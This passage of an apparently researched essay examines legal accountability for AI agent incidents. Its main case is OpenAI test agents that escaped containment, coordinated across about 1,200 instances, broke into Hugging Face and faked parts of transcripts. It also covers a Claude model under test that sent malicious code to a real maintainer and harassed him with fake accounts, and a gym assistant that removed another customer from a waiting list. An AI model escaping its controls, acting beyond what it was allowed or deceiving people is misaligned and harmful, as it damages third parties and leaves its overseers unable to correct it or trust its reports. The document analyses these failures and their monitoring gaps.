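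### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They identified which systems the intruder had entered and which credentials it had touched, but not who was behind it or which model it ran on. They reported the break-in to law enforcement.

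Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had left the test environment to look for a way to pass. OpenAI had developed, deployed and evaluated the models itself, with no vendor or customer in between, so the many-hands problem was much smaller than in most cases.

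OpenAI published a longer account on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". It made several admissions that a lawyer for the other side would be glad to have:

- An internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.
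- OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of its models in much of its other work, but did not run it on these tests. By its own estimate, the version it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- It had not applied the protections that customers' versions of the models have. When it tested some of them later, they cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
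- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and most of the agents' discussions concerned tasks from this group.

The third admission needs careful interpretation, because a test of how dangerous a model can be has to leave some protections off. But that does not explain why nobody monitored the agents, since monitoring would not have interfered with the test.

OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company and named no individual. Its account does not establish whether anyone had clear authority to halt the tests in May, but the reforms it announced suggest that this was a weakness, as they include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff must now also pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

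#### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators reviewed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

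Few companies have let outsiders examine a failure in such detail, but the investigators answered only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI restricted them to the days around the attack, so they did not examine the missed warnings in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems (Fortune, 2026). Their remit also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report indicates, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

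In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave a detailed account to a forum that it had chosen and could dismiss. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its cause.

#### Where the accounts differ

The companies' accounts of who noticed the attack are inconsistent. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its August timeline, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, eight days had passed since the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had already told the public. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging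 Face informed it. The difference matters because the state accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring.

Accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported that they wanted the test solutions. METR concluded that they had mostly found a way to produce the answers already, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part in it, while others wrote that it was outside their task and joined in anyway. Anyone who had to prove what "the agents" intended would have to choose among hundreds of transcripts. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small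 scale.

#### A private lawsuit

Hugging Face had the clearest claim against OpenAI but has not sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for using OpenAI's models in cyber defence. Neither company has announced any payment.

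On 29 September, the legal non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of violating California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST wants legal fees and a court order against further break-ins, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

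LASST must first show that it was itself injured. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. A judge may well think that LASST chose to do this. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company's account describes people who failed to understand what was happening. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face while doing her job, a court could often treat her knowledge as the company's. Whether a court can do the same with an AI agent's reasoning text is an open question. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* made the broader point in August that computer misuse laws assume a human intruder who acts with intent.

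### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The account below is the state's, and no court has tested it yet.

The California Attorney General's Office makes two claims against OpenAI in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it removed safeguards, departed from its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of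 people. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) lists other incidents that the state describes, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

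The number 80 is hard to interpret without the underlying records. It could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as agents that broke into another company. Judging the risk also requires knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Only OpenAI could supply this information, and the state alleges that it would not. It allegedly answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

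OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company cites its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its warnings to affected organisations. It promises to keep working with the attorney general, but objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

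This objection has some merit, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic found its Claude models had breached three real companies during evaluations. But if the whole industry has the problem, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it could not have expected it. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

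#### What the state wants

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to

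80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is about what METR's free use of the models was worth. A court could set a much higher fine by counting a misleading statement once for every customer who relied on it. Even so, court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than fines, because a judge could tell the company how to run its tests and, unlike METR, could punish it for refusing.

None of this is designed mainly to compensate Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Its customers are even further from a remedy. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and the owners of those datasets had no part in OpenAI's test.

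#### Why the state sued over safeguards and statements

California's case concentrated on what people at OpenAI knew, decided and told the public. This has several advantages over a case built around what the agents did and were trying to do.

The evidence is more familiar to judges, who have long experience of comparing a company's public assurances with its internal emails but none of deciding whether 700 agents shared a purpose. The state can accept that the agents were unpredictable and argue that OpenAI should have contained and watched them for that reason, so it does not need to explain why one agent joined the attack and another withdrew. Matthias thought that unpredictability would free the people behind a learning machine from responsibility, but California's argument treats known unpredictability as a reason to hold them responsible.

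The state does not need Hugging Face's cooperation, and it can combine many incidents in one case. It can also ask for changes before the next break-in, whereas a claim for damages would address the last one.

The state's approach has weaknesses too. OpenAI can argue that there is no continuing nuisance to remove because it has rebuilt its test environment, and that break-ins at particular organisations do not interfere with a right of the general public. This is presumably one reason the state lists so many other incidents. California courts have applied public nuisance broadly before, holding paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous. But those manufacturers had sold their product for use in people's homes, while OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. For the claim about misleading statements, the state will have to identify particular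 assurances and prove that they were likely to deceive people, and a vague promise to take safety seriously may not be enough.

A business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it violates another statute. If the state relied on the computer crime law as that statute, as LASST does, it too would have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

#### Would AB 316 matter?

California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and it seems to fit this incident well. OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is close to the forbidden defence. LASST cites the statute to stop OpenAI from using that defence.

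AB 316 would probably make little difference to either lawsuit, because it removes a defence and LASST's main difficulty is proving its own case. A judge could forbid OpenAI to blame its agents and still find that nobody at the company had knowingly accessed Hugging Face's servers. For the statute to apply, LASST would also have to show that its staff's lost hours were "a harm to the plaintiff" caused by AI.

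California needs AB 316 even less, because it already treats the agents' autonomy as part of what OpenAI did wrong. Under AB 316, OpenAI could also still argue that nobody could have foreseen its agents using security flaws that no human had yet discovered. California would answer that a company that pays for a test of hacking ability can foresee hacking, whichever flaws the agents use.

The statute would be most useful to someone like Hugging Face in an ordinary negligence claim, where the developer might otherwise argue that its agents were an independent cause of the damage.

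### A test with two organisations behind it

OpenAI could not blame an outside evaluator for its test, but responsibility was more divided in another incident that July. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, although the maintainer presumably lost some time.

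Anthropic had trained the model and the institute ran the test, which makes the institute roughly the deployer. Both published reports in October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic explains that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations therefore bear some responsibility, the institute because it let a test reach a stranger and Anthropic because its model was willing to deceive that person.

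*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the institute replayed the scenario to check whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the test, which could have excused the attack. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A replay like this is much better evidence than a transcript alone.

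The result weakens any defence that the institute's set-up merely confused the model, and so makes Anthropic's training look more important. It does not reduce the institute's share of the responsibility, because anyone who tests a model's hacking ability has to assume that it may attack whatever it can reach, and this model could not have reached the maintainer without internet access.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

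Both organisations investigated and published accounts, so an outsider can compare the two, which is not possible when a single company reports on itself. But neither organisation was a court or a regulator acting for the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in research.

### The gym class

Large companies and government bodies have security teams to reconstruct what went wrong, but agents also work for private individuals. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported an incident involving an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised it the next day. The assistant changed a booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

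The Directorate treats the incident as an example of the behaviour risks in the joint guidance. It repeats the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and recommends keeping a human in the loop, particularly where the agent might affect other people. It also advises businesses to secure their websites.

This is sensible, but the first part would not have helped much. Most people would consider booking a gym class a very low-risk task. It was risky because the agent could change other customers' bookings, which the user probably did not know. An approval request before each change might have worked if it mentioned the other customer.

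The Directorate blames nobody in particular. The user set the goal and benefited, but had not asked for anyone to lose a place. The assistant's vendor could have made it follow the gym's rules, and the booking system's supplier could have prevented customers from editing each other's places in the queue. Most people would blame a member who personally found and used the same flaw, but they would be less sure about blaming one whose software did it overnight.

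The other customer had lost a place on a waiting list, which is too little for a lawsuit and hard to value in money. The Directorate's summary mentions no compensation. The gym is still a suitable forum, because it has rules and can enforce them. It could ask the user what happened, restore the other customer's place and suspend the user's online booking if it happened again. To do any of this, it would have to know that an agent had made the change and on whose behalf. A booking system that recorded only the change would leave the customer to assume a glitch.

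A private user also has no named owner, risk team or unified log to rely on, so most of the preparation for these cases has to come from vendors and the websites that agents use.

### What the cases have in common

In all six cases, someone could have prevented the harm without predicting the agent's exact behaviour. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own rules. Replit could have kept the agent away from live databases, and OpenAI could have turned on its monitors. *Mobley* may turn out differently, since nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated, but Workday and its customers could have tested whether it did.

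The cases also differ in ways that seem to depend on who held the records.

| Case | Most useful record | Who held it | What the harmed person could establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Screenshot of the conversation | The customer | What the chatbot told him |
| *Mobley* | Scores and settings of the software | The vendor and the employers | That he was rejected, and how quickly |
| Replit | Screenshots and the database's restore function | The user and the vendor | What he had told the agent, and that the data was gone |
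| Hugging Face | Server logs, and transcripts of the agents' work | The victim had the logs, OpenAI the transcripts | What the intruder did, but not who it was |
| AI Security Institute | Transcripts and replays | The evaluator and the developer | Probably only that someone had sent bad code |
| Gym booking | The booking system's history | The gym or its supplier | Perhaps nothing |

Moffatt and Lemkin could prove the essential facts themselves, and each got an answer from the company involved fairly soon, although Moffatt needed a tribunal to get one he could accept. Hugging Face had excellent logs but didn't know whom to hold responsible until OpenAI came forward. If the agents had carried credentials that identified their operator, Hugging Face might have found out on the first day. But agents that were stealing credentials probably would not have presented their own.

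Replit and OpenAI both acknowledged their incidents before any court required them to. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's own report or from investigators it invited, and LASST then based much of its complaint on these documents. Other companies may conclude that being candid will hurt them, which is the danger Ramakrishnan describes in relying on lawsuits. A court could reduce that danger by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

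These six cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often agents cause harm or what kind of harm is typical. Each became public for an unusual reason: a customer was stubborn enough to pursue a few hundred dollars, a user had a large following, or the attack hit a well-known company. Two happened in tests with deliberately reduced safeguards. A misdirected payment like the one in the invented invoice case would probably end with an apology and a second transfer, without any press coverage. Other errors go unnoticed by the people they affect. The many tasks that agents complete without trouble do not make the news either, so these cases could make harm seem more or less common than it is.

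If California is right, the public had heard about 27 of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, or about a third, even though the company is under intense scrutiny. This assumes that both numbers count the same kind of event.
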